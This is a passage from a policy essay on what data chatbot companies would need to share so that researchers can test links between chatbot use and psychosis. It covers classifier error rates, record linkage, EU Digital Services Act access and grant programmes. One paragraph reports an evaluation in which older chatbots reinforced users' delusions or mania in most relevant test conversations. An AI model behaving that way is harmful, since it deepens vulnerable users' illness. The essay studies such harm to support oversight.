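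Researchers should publish their plan before the first region gets the new model. The main outcome could be a first psychotic episode of any kind within 12 months, with relapses and days in hospital as separate outcomes for people who have been psychotic before. The plan should define a heavy user and specify the delay allowed between exposure and diagnosis. It should also include outcomes that a chatbot is very unlikely to affect, such as appendicitis. If recorded appendicitis rises along with psychosis, the hospitals have probably changed how they record illness. Running the same analysis with a false launch date a year earlier would show whether the regions were already diverging.

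Some launches happening now could serve as natural experiments. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", AI agents that keep working between conversations, but at first withheld them from individual subscribers to its Pro plans in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. A month later it began letting some American subscribers text with their dots, which can also text first. A chatbot that starts conversations might keep a sleepless person awake, or might get them to talk to someone. There are probably too few subscribers to study new psychotic illness, but researchers in countries still waiting for the feature could start measuring sleep and early symptoms before it arrives.

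## The data that AI companies would need to share

To use a staggered launch as a natural experiment, researchers need to know which users had which model on which day, and only the company has that record. Companies also have records of how long users chatted, which warnings they saw, and what the company's own unpublished experiments found. A request for particular records, each tied to a test that requires it, is harder to answer with a blog post than a general call for transparency.

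### A specification by test

The table lists the minimum data a company would have to provide for each of ten tests. A secure environment is a computer system on which approved researchers can analyse individual records but can't copy them out.

| Test | Minimum data | Level of detail | Safest form of release | Users' messages needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many users would fall ill anyway? | Users by age, country and hours of use | Monthly totals | Public table | No |
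| Did illness rise after a model change? | Share of users on each version, and dates of all launches and withdrawals | Daily totals by region | Public table | No |
| Does a new model cause illness? | Random assignments, including holdouts, and the version each user received | One record per person, linked to diagnoses | Secure environment | No |
| Do heavy users fall ill more often? | Minutes of use, model version and settings | One record per person per week, linked to diagnoses | Secure environment | No |
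| Does night-time use come before illness? | Session lengths and local time of day | One record per person per day, linked to diagnoses | Secure environment | No |
| Are signs of crisis becoming more common? | Classifier flags, thresholds, error rates and dates of change | Weekly totals for each classifier version | Public table | Only a sample, to measure errors |
| Do warnings and break reminders help? | What each user saw and when, who was randomly spared it, and what happened next | One record per warning | Secure environment | No |
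| How did the model that patients used behave? | Retired versions with their original instructions, memory and filters | Exact version by date | Supervised access for auditors | No, auditors can simulate users |
| Who raised a delusional idea first? | Complete conversations, including rejected replies | Every message, with its time and model | Donation by users, then a secure environment | Yes |
| Has the company already tested this? | Plans and results of internal studies, including null results | One entry per study | Public register | No |

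Eight of the ten tests need no messages from users, so a company could support most of this research without showing anyone a conversation.

### Details that change the results

Companies should report how many users fall into each band of daily use, because an average hides the people most likely to come to harm. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers use ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). An average of 15 minutes could mean that every teenager used it for 15 minutes, or that 98 in 100 used it for 11 minutes and the other two for three and a half hours.

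OpenAI has said that less than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours straight, but we need to know what period that figure covers to interpret it. If 2% do so on a typical day, the group is probably far more worrying than if 2% do so at least once in several months. OpenAI should also report how many ages users gave themselves and how many its software guessed, since ChatGPT's teen mode relies on both.

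For each user, the data should show the exact model version, its hidden instructions, and whether memory, voice or a custom personality was on. It should also distinguish the model the company assigned from the model that replied. In October 2025, OpenAI described redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Distressed users would then get more of their replies from the safer models, which could make those models appear to cause distress. Comparing users by assigned model avoids this mistake.

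Session times should be in the user's local time, because researchers want to know whether people are losing sleep. Most analyses wouldn't need every timestamp, only total minutes, minutes between midnight and 5 a.m., and the length of the longest session. The company also has to define a session, because a user may fall asleep with a chat open.

Records of warnings are useful only if researchers know what would have happened without the warning. When ChatGPT showed teenagers a break reminder, nearly half paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work, but many long conversations would stop in any given five minutes without a reminder. If 40% of equally long conversations did so (an invented figure), the reminder would have raised the share that stopped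 by less than ten percentage points. OpenAI could measure the effect by randomly withholding the reminder from a small share of sessions.

Auditors would need to test retired models with the hidden instructions, memory systems and filters that the consumer apps used. In an evaluation published in August 2026, Transluce, which tests AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, compared with 2% to 36% for the newest models. But Transluce could test the older models only through the programming interface, because the consumer apps no longer offered them. Other safeguards in those apps may have changed how the models behaved. A company could keep each old version running privately for auditors, with all these components, without offering it to the public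 again.

Three former US consumer protection officials, in a Georgetown Law brief (2025), are among those asking companies to publish their internal studies, including any research on whether long-term memory reinforces unsafe beliefs and whether sycophancy increases with session length. Companies should register each study before it starts, so that they can't decide what to reveal after seeing the results. The register should include null results, because a reader who sees only the apparent effects can't tell which arose by chance. Each entry would need only the question, the method, the number of people and the result, which would protect most commercial secrets.

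### Why flags without error rates mislead

A risk classifier is software that scores conversations for signs of a problem, such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and flags those above a threshold. When a condition is rare, wrong flags can outnumber correct ones, as the discussion of OpenAI's 0.07% showed. Suppose that 0.05% of users are truly in crisis, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users:

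flagged = (0.9 × 500) + (0.001 × 999,500) ≈ 450 + 1,000 = 1,450

The classifier flags about 0.145% of users, nearly three times the true share, and about two thirds of the flags are wrong. If the company published both error rates, anyone could correct the figure:

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

true share = (0.145% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.05%

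The correction depends heavily on the false-flag rate. If that rate were 0.12% instead of 0.1%, the same number of flags would imply that only 0.028% of users were in crisis, so the company should also publish the uncertainty in its error rates.

Trends can mislead even more than single figures. Suppose the share of users in crisis doubles to 0.1% over a year, while the company halves its classifier's false-flag rate to 0.05%. Of a million users, the classifier would now flag about 900 correctly and 500 wrongly, or 0.14% in total. The published rate would fall slightly even though the share of users in crisis had doubled. To keep such changes from misleading readers, the company should publish the date of every change to a classifier or its threshold, and run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a few weeks.

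Wrong flags are fairly easy to measure. If clinicians check 1,000 randomly chosen flags, they can estimate the share that is correct to within about three percentage points. Missed cases are much harder to measure, because in the first example only one unflagged user in 20,000 is in crisis. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would probably contain none. Clinicians should therefore look mainly at users who scored just below the threshold, and testers should run conversations whose content they already know through the system.

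*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute at the non-profit Common Sense Media, describes tests of ChatGPT's teen mode. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no parental alerts. Across 450 test prompts, the system sent two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

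OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some accounts for long enough. Records showing when alerts became active on each account and whether the classifier flagged each conversation would settle this dispute. They would also show whether the classifier missed the danger, or flagged it but the system failed to alert the parent.

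Classifiers can also make heavy users look more troubled than they are. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Phang, Lampe and colleagues, warns that if a single message is enough to flag a conversation, long conversations will attract more false flags. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000, a 10-message conversation has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged and a 200-message conversation has an 18% chance. A company that compared heavy and light users by counting flagged conversations could find a large difference even if both groups were equally well.

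A company must also define what it is counting. The medical reference service epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which the share concerning mental health depended almost entirely on how researchers defined it. The share was 0.21% when they counted only conversations in which an identifiable real person sought help for a psychological problem. Clinicians who check the flags would also disagree about some of them, as they did about replies in the audits. Those who worked with OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a chatbot's reply was desirable.

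### Linking accounts to health records

Researchers can join a company's records to hospital diagnoses without either side learning what the other knows.

The company first asks users in the app whether researchers may link their account to their health records, and explains that nobody will read their conversations. It should ask people while they are well and, if the study includes a holdout, before it assigns anyone to a model. Where the law allows research on health records without individual consent, an ethics committee could approve a study without it, but the company would still need a legal basis for sharing its own data.

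A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, then matches the company's users to people in the health service's records. The company sends it the name, date of birth and a random study number for each person who agreed. The health service sends names and dates of birth for the whole population, so that being on its list doesn't reveal that someone is a patient, and adds its own random numbers. The third party works out which numbers belong to the same person, passes on only the pairs of numbers, and deletes the names. It learns who uses the chatbot, but not how they use it or whether they have been ill.

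The company and the health service send everything else directly to a secure environment. The company provides hours of use, model versions and dates under its study numbers, and the health service provides diagnoses and dates under its own. Staff there use the pairs of numbers to join the records, and researchers analyse the joined records inside the environment. This prevents the company from learning which of its users became ill and the health service from learning which of its patients used the chatbot. Statistics agencies in several countries already link tax, school and hospital records similarly.

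Only totals leave the secure environment, after staff have checked that no table identifies anyone. Staff usually hide very small counts, but readers can sometimes work these out by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if the table leaves it out. Psychosis is rare enough that tables about it will often have this problem, so researchers should plan a few broad comparisons instead of dividing the cases by age, sex, town and month.

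The matching will contain mistakes, since people use false birth dates, share accounts or have several, but these need not ruin a study. Suppose that heavy users have 50 new cases per 100,000 people a year and everyone else has 25. If one in ten heavy users' accounts is matched to the wrong person, and those people have the lower rate, heavy users will appear to have 47.5 cases per 100,000. That is 1.9 times the rate among everyone else, instead of twice the rate.

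Refusals are a bigger problem. The staggered launch described earlier would need about 320,000 heavy users with linked records. If one in five agrees, the company has to ask 1.6 million. If those 1.6 million are the heaviest 5% of users, the company needs 32 million users in total. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a survey that found roughly half of Americans use a chatbot every week. At that rate, the study would need a country of about 64 million people with national health records, or several smaller countries working together. The company could publish, only in aggregate, the ages and hours of use of those who agreed and those who refused, to help researchers judge how unusual the volunteers are.

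### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a company that shared those conversations with researchers could expose them even if it removed every name. For example, a woman might write that she is the only midwife on her island, that her brother drowned in March, and that she has begun to hear his voice. Software can delete her name and phone number, but anyone from the island would still recognise her and learn that she may be ill. A researcher studying delusions couldn't just remove the details about her brother, because the delusion may be about him.

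Recent reporting suggests that the risk to privacy is real. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information. The readers are outside contractors who see anonymised conversations, but OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive details may remain visible, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). Companies also read some conversations for safety. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it reviews. Company staff or contractors may therefore read the chats of users who refuse to take part in research, but this doesn't give researchers permission to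 read more.

Covert research could especially harm the people it is meant to help. If researchers read the messages of a man who believes that strangers are monitoring him, without asking him, they would make his belief true, and he might then avoid doctors as well as chatbots. Other people might stop mentioning suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that would have referred them to a crisis line. The company would then flag fewer conversations and might mistake people's silence for an improvement in their mental health.

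Anthropic has tested a way for outside researchers to study conversations without seeing them. In its Anthropic Insights system, Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each one, such as whether the chatbot disagreed with the user. The system groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. In a pilot that began in February 2026, researchers at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, chose the questions and received only descriptions and counts. Each team's results covered about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups before sharing them.

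Anthropic then gave the results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who tried for two weeks to identify users and failed. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project. Their failure to identify users is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out future success, especially as AI models get better at the task. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

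The same privacy protections limit what Insights can show about cause. Each study draws a new random sample, and Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis before following people over time. Insights can therefore estimate how often Claude disagrees with users who express strange beliefs, but not whether those users later became ill. Anthropic also warns that Claude will find problems even in ordinary conversations if researchers ask it to name one in every conversation. A question about delusions would need to include "nothing notable" as a possible answer.

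Records without messages can also identify people. Someone who knows which nights a colleague was awake might pick out that colleague from a list of session times, which is another reason to share nightly totals instead of timestamps. Flags are even more sensitive, because a leaked list would label people as possibly psychotic, and in the example above the label would be wrong for most of them. These individual records should never leave a secure environment, even without names.

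Testing whether the user or the chatbot first raised a delusional idea requires full conversations, and the fairest way to get them is from people who choose to donate them. But these conversations may describe relatives who never agreed to be included. Researchers could remove relatives' names, limit how many people read each conversation, and publish quotations only with the donor's permission and with identifying details disguised.

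### What companies have published so far

The study by Phang and colleagues is one of the most useful company publications because it includes both data from ordinary ChatGPT users and a randomised trial, the four-week experiment with the MIT Media Lab described earlier. The team ran 25 automated classifiers on more than three million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, dependence or the use of pet names. No person read the conversations, and the team stored only the classifiers' answers. It linked these to internal user numbers so it could follow about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. The team also collected 4,076 responses to a survey shown in ChatGPT.

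Even among heavy users, most people rarely triggered most classifiers, while a few did so in more than half of their conversations. Over the three months, most people's emotional use stayed level or declined, but a small group's increased. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in those people's lives caused the increase. They had no diagnoses, and OpenAI doesn't collect some basic facts about users, such as their gender.

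In a preliminary sample of ordinary conversations, most classifiers detected emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where researchers decided who used voice, there was no clear difference. Phang and colleagues suggest that people looking for an emotional connection choose voice. If OpenAI had published only the first result, many readers would have concluded that voice makes people emotional, when much of the difference was probably a selection effect.

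OpenAI's later publications mostly concern how many users show signs of a problem and how well the model replies. The October 2025 post that gave the 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Georgetown Law objects that OpenAI did not describe its method in detail or commit to regular updates. Platformer hoped for new figures within a year that would show whether the harms had become less common, but they could show this only if OpenAI kept its method stable and published its error rates.

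OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) follows better practice by comparing two dated versions of the model, from 15 August and 3 October. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, of replies in realistic mental health conversations. Both help outsiders judge the chatbot's replies, but neither includes data on what happened to users afterwards. The figures on teenagers' use contain no health outcomes either.

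Anthropic has published more about conversations than about people. For a 2025 study of how people use Claude for support, advice and companionship, it sampled 4,459,238 conversations. It also released the exact results that the three teams in its outside research pilot received. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) examined about 2,000 Claude users and found that their wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. But people who are doing well may find it easier to use AI deliberately, so the link doesn't show that a better approach improves wellbeing.

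Some of the most useful releases came from cooperation with outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, and Transluce published a dataset based on it. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare consumer apps with programming interfaces. Transluce released a template of its legal agreements with the three companies, which other evaluators could reuse.

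Companies would need to share more than their total number of users. Google claims over 750 million active users for Gemini, according to Mills Rodrigo. At the incidence rates given earlier, we would expect about 41,000 to 330,000 new psychotic disorders among them each year, depending on their ages. A breakdown by age and country would remove most of that uncertainty with almost no risk to privacy.

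Transluce also tested Meta's models, but it does not list Meta among the companies that gave special access. Meta's users can talk to different AI personas, and Mills Rodrigo mentions a 76-year-old man who never came home from a trip to "visit" one. Meta's records would therefore need an extra field identifying the persona. If two personas run on the same model, the model version alone would not distinguish one that flirts with users from one that helps with recipes. After the dispute over Facebook's emergency measures in 2020, any agreement with Meta should also require a dated list of every other change to the product during a study.

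Character.AI could help researchers study the effects of its ban on under-18s by publishing the number of active accounts and the hours of use for each day before and after the ban, with separate figures for users who had given their age as 17 and as 18. Researchers would then know how much the ban reduced use before they looked for any change in the two groups' health.

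## Getting access without losing independence

The companies that hold the records described above have a stake in what researchers find in them. A company that grants access may influence the research questions, delay releasing the data or end the arrangement. The table shows who controls each stage of the research for each of the main ways of getting evidence.

| Route | Who chooses the question | Who holds the data | Who can stop publication | Who can check the result |
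|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint study with the company | Both sides, within limits the company sets | The company | Depends on the contract; the company can refuse to start | People the company admits |
| Data set for approved researchers | The researchers | The company prepares it | Usually nobody, but the company can delay the data | Other approved researchers, though not against the original records |
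| Public monitoring tool | Anyone with access | The company | Nobody, but the company can close the tool | Anyone with access |
| Access under EU law | The researchers, within a legal list of risks | The company, a third party or the researchers | Nobody outright, but confidentiality limits what can appear | Only researchers with regulatory approval |
| Order from a US regulator | The regulator | The company and the regulator | The regulator | The regulator's staff |
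| Lawsuit | The lawyers | Both sides | A judge can seal documents; the parties can settle | Each side's experts |
| Company grant without data | The researchers, within the company's topics | The researchers | Depends on the grant agreement | Anyone the researchers allow |
| Chat logs donated by users | The researchers | The researchers | Nobody outside the team | Others, if the donors consent |

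Donated logs leave the company with the least control, but researchers can't tell from them which users the company randomly assigned to which model. To get that information, they need either the company's cooperation or a law that compels it.

### What researchers learned from Facebook

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One in April 2018 to let researchers study Facebook's data without Facebook controlling the results. A small commission of academics could see confidential information about what data existed, and in return agreed not to publish research based on it. Other academics proposed the studies, charitable foundations paid for them, and Facebook had no right to approve the papers.

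Facebook still had to supply the data, which the founders had expected to take months. The main data set came out only in February 2020, after the foundations had threatened to withdraw. It covered about 38 million web links that people had shared on Facebook. Facebook had added random noise to the counts so that nobody could work out what any one person had done. Such noise would be a bigger problem in research on psychosis. If it typically shifts a count by 20, it hardly matters for a link with 50,000 clicks, but it could easily hide a rise from 40 cases of illness to 60.

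In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data it had given researchers left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it couldn't infer. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino in Italy had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published that summer. Researchers had been using the data for well over a year, and any study that used it to examine how Americans shared news would have described mainly people with visible political interests.

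Giglietto found the fault because he had a second source to compare with the first. Researchers who receive a chatbot company's records should arrange a second source in advance. They could ask 500 volunteers to log their hours of use and export their chat histories, then check these against the company's figures for the same accounts.

CrowdTangle, a tool that Facebook bought in 2016, let researchers and journalists track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram without proposing a study first. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Meta closed it in 2024, a year after Twitter (now X) withdrew academics' free access to its data. Meta offered a replacement, but to a narrower group of users. A cohort study of psychosis might need the same measurements for ten years, so it can't safely depend on a tool that a company may close at any time.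 Anthropic's pilot for outside researchers has the same weakness, however well it protects privacy.

Meta agreed to stronger terms for the experiments around the 2020 US election, though scientists still dispute how to interpret the results. The outside academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers they led. Meta also let Michael Wagner, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observe the project. In *Science* in 2023, Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said the project was not a model for others to follow. He called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics couldn't ask for records they didn't know existed.

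Wagner's criticism is compatible with his praise. Registered plans and a right to publish protect a study once it has begun, but the company still decides whether to allow it and what outside researchers learn about its systems.

### The companies' reasons

Companies have good reasons to be careful about sharing data with researchers. In 2018 it emerged that an academic had used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users and had passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Most of those users were friends of people who had taken the quiz and had never taken it themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion the following year and imposed new privacy duties. A leak of chatbot conversations could do even more damage.

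Some companies have overstated the privacy argument. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts with data from volunteers' browsers, citing its settlement with the FTC. Samuel Levine, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, publicly replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. According to Bruns's conference notes, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), platforms also told EU officials that researchers would be careless with sensitive data, although the platforms regularly sell such data.

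Levine later co-wrote the Georgetown Law brief on chatbots, which asks companies how many outside researchers they have given access, how many they have refused or delayed, and why. The answers would help the public judge whether privacy is the real obstacle. A company that withholds message texts but shares daily totals is probably worried about privacy. A company that withholds both may be more worried about the findings, especially if families are suing it.

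### A legal right to data in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, with the strictest rules for services that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once the European Commission has designated such a service, Article 40 lets researchers ask the company directly for data that is already public and apply to a regulator for non-public data. The public data is of little use for studying private conversations. The detailed rules for applying for non-public data, known as the delegated act, came into force on 29 October 2025.

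The research must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU or a company's measures against one. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and the rights of the child
- harm to public debate, elections or public security
- harm to public health or minors, gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical or mental well-being

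A study of chatbots and psychosis would fit the last group.

Applicants must belong to a research organisation, such as a university or a civil society group that does scientific research. Bruns notes that applicants need not be based in the EU. They must disclose their funding, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure, justify each type of data and the period it covers, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

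Researchers can apply through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator where the company has its EU base makes the decision. For OpenAI, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. It has 80 working days to reject the application or send the company a "reasoned request", which specifies the data, the form of access and a starting date. It can extend this deadline if it explains why.

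The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), it can do so if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency adds that commercial concerns may justify a more secure form of access, but not automatic refusal. A company that thinks the researchers aren't entitled to any data may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, according to the law firm Matheson. Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the Commission can fine companies that break the Act up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

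The rules suit many of the tests described earlier. Researchers may request any type of data that meets the conditions, so they could ask OpenAI for model versions, session lengths and the results of its own experiments. They could analyse these in a secure environment run by a third party. The Commission also wants researchers to be able to combine company data with other sources, which would help a team that has consent to link accounts to hospital records.

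Article 40 gives researchers access to data but doesn't oblige a company to run a new experiment. Researchers could ask for the records of a holdout that OpenAI had already run, but they couldn't make OpenAI withhold a new model from randomly chosen users. They would also have to apply separately for each company's data, so a comparison of two companies' chatbots could stall if a regulator approved only one application.

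Checking the results is difficult too. Researchers are not allowed to show the data to a journal's reviewers or to colleagues not named in the application, and adding a team member requires a new application. But Coimisiún na Meán sets no limit on the size of a team, so applicants could include a second group from the start to repeat the main analysis without seeing the first group's code.

### How one application failed

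Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied with a colleague for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the application portal opened. Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

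Some of the reasons were mundane. The team hadn't proved that its members worked at universities, because the documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. It also hadn't shown that its security was adequate, justified the data and time periods it wanted, or explained what it would publish. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the result. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise treating an application as a legal case, involving lawyers, data protection staff and security staff from the start.

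A psychosis study would have to meet at least as high a standard, since it needs health data. The researchers would have to explain, for example, why they need two years of session times rather than weekly totals. The planning described in earlier sections, especially a precise estimand (the exact quantity a study tries to measure), would help them justify every field they request.

### ChatGPT's designation

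The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The Commission's list of designated services, updated on 6 November, puts ChatGPT's monthly users in the EU at 159.1 million. No other standalone chatbot is on the list, so researchers cannot use Article 40 to get data from Claude, Character.AI or Replika. They may be able to get data from chatbots built into designated platforms. In January 2026, for instance, the Commission began to investigate Grok, xAI's chatbot, as part of its supervision of X.

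It isn't yet clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine, and says the Commission can investigate "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million are users of the search function, while many conversations involve no web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, but consider the question open. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor quoted by The Next Web, thinks ChatGPT also resembles a publisher of its own content, a role the Act wasn't written for.

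This question could determine whether the Act is useful for research on psychosis. A man could spend six hours telling ChatGPT that his neighbours are sending him signals without the chatbot ever searching the web, and OpenAI could argue that such a conversation falls outside the designated service. The Commission still lists the full decision as "not yet available", so researchers can't check its exact scope.

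OpenAI's additional duties begin by January 2027. If researchers apply in the first week of January and the regulator uses its full 80 working days, they will have an answer in late April. Any objection from OpenAI would delay it further.

No researcher seems to have received non-public data from any company under Article 40 so far. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. Bruns noted in mid-September that regulators had approved none. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that month that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using Article 40 access to study Google's AI summaries, but AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* mentions only a request.

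The Commission has enforced researchers' right to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers, as Tech Policy Press reports. A similar fine over non-public data would be a better test of whether researchers can use Article 40 to get the records they need to study chatbots.

### American and British powers

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's parent company, to provide information. *The Experiment Already Running* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the orders cover examples of replies on sensitive topics, statistics on sensitive conversations with minors, and the safeguards the companies have tested. The companies must answer, but their answers go to the FTC, which decides what to publish.

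The FTC's chatbot report could take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At the same pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029. The inquiry's focus on minors also leaves out people aged 18 to 24, in whom new psychotic disorders are especially common.

California's Senate Bill 243, which covers companion chatbots, has been in force since January 2026. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they referred users to crisis services and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

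These reports will help little with research on psychosis because they count referrals for suicidal thoughts. Without the number of users and the software's error rates, a rise in the total will be as hard to interpret as a rise in flagged conversations. The law also doesn't require companies to give researchers individual records.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make rules requiring online services to share information with researchers, but researchers gain nothing until those rules are made. In September 2026, an expert taskforce looking at social media rather than chatbots was still describing "significant barriers", according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026).

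The communications regulator, Ofcom, can already demand information for its own work, but companies resist. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* that X called one demand "the most burdensome" it had received from any regulator. Researchers have less power than Ofcom, so they should expect at least as much resistance.

### Evidence from lawsuits

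Lawsuits can reveal internal research that a company has chosen not to publish. Before a US trial, each side must hand over relevant documents, a stage called discovery. In a case against Meta, court filings unsealed in November 2025 described an unpublished experiment from 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and the plaintiffs alleged that Meta then shut the project down. Meta said the study's method was flawed. Outsiders would need the full data to judge that criticism, but they might not have known about the experiment without the lawsuit.

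Courts can also make companies disclose users' conversations during discovery. In a copyright case involving *The New York Times*, a judge ordered OpenAI in late 2025 to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, despite its privacy objections. But the newspaper's lawyers were looking for copied articles, and they can't simply pass the conversations to psychiatrists, because court orders usually restrict such material to the case.

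Documents that become public through lawsuits are also a biased sample. Plaintiffs quote the passages that help them, and a settlement can keep the rest sealed. Boutopoulou reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to a multi-billion-dollar settlement over alleged harm to young users. A settlement may protect teenagers sooner than a trial would but leave researchers with less evidence.

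Lawsuits about chatbots are at an early stage. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. A court has since combined the pretrial stage of about a dozen cases against the company, and in October 2026 SmarterArticles reported that no trial date had been set. OpenAI denies the claims. Researchers who want to advise either side and later publish anonymised findings should ask for permission to publish before they agree to take part.

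### Research that OpenAI pays for

OpenAI has run two grant programmes on related subjects. The first, described in its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), offered up to $2 million in total and drew more than 1,000 applications. OpenAI asked for results such as data sets and tests that could inform its own safety work.

The second opened on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) commits $5 million to research on people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. The grants cover emotional development, relationships, patterns of use and safeguards. OpenAI may favour studies of ChatGPT. Psychosis isn't among the listed priorities, but a grantee could measure unusual beliefs and sleep now and follow the same teenagers into the ages of highest risk.

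OpenAI doesn't offer grantees any user data. Applicants must explain how they will recruit participants, and they would have to collect records of chatbot use themselves. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (2025), J. Nathan Matias and Avriel Epps criticised the first programme for this kind of gap. They argued that companies give small sums to studies that are bound to fail because the companies withhold the necessary information.

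That criticism is too harsh for studies that don't need company records, such as interviews with patients or questionnaires in clinics, but it is fair for the larger questions. A trial of 1,800 high-risk patients on a $1 million grant would have about $560 per patient for recruitment, a year of follow-up and clinical assessments, which is probably not enough. And without OpenAI's data, researchers can't show whether people it assigned to one model became ill more often than people it assigned to another, however large their grant.

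The timetable also favours short projects. OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by 13 November and wants an update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings where appropriate. SmarterArticles points out that ethics approval alone could take up half that time.

Taking money from OpenAI could also make it harder to get data under EU law. The regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says that applicants must show they are independent of commercial interests, and that disclosing those interests isn't enough. It doesn't say that an earlier grant from the company disqualifies anyone, but a team planning to request ChatGPT data in 2027 should ask the regulator about this before accepting the money.

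### Terms that would protect a study

OpenAI's selection criteria include independence, and one consideration is whether a project can produce trustworthy findings that may be unfavourable to AI companies. OpenAI also asks applicants to disclose conflicts of interest. These steps help, but the published terms lack three stronger protections.

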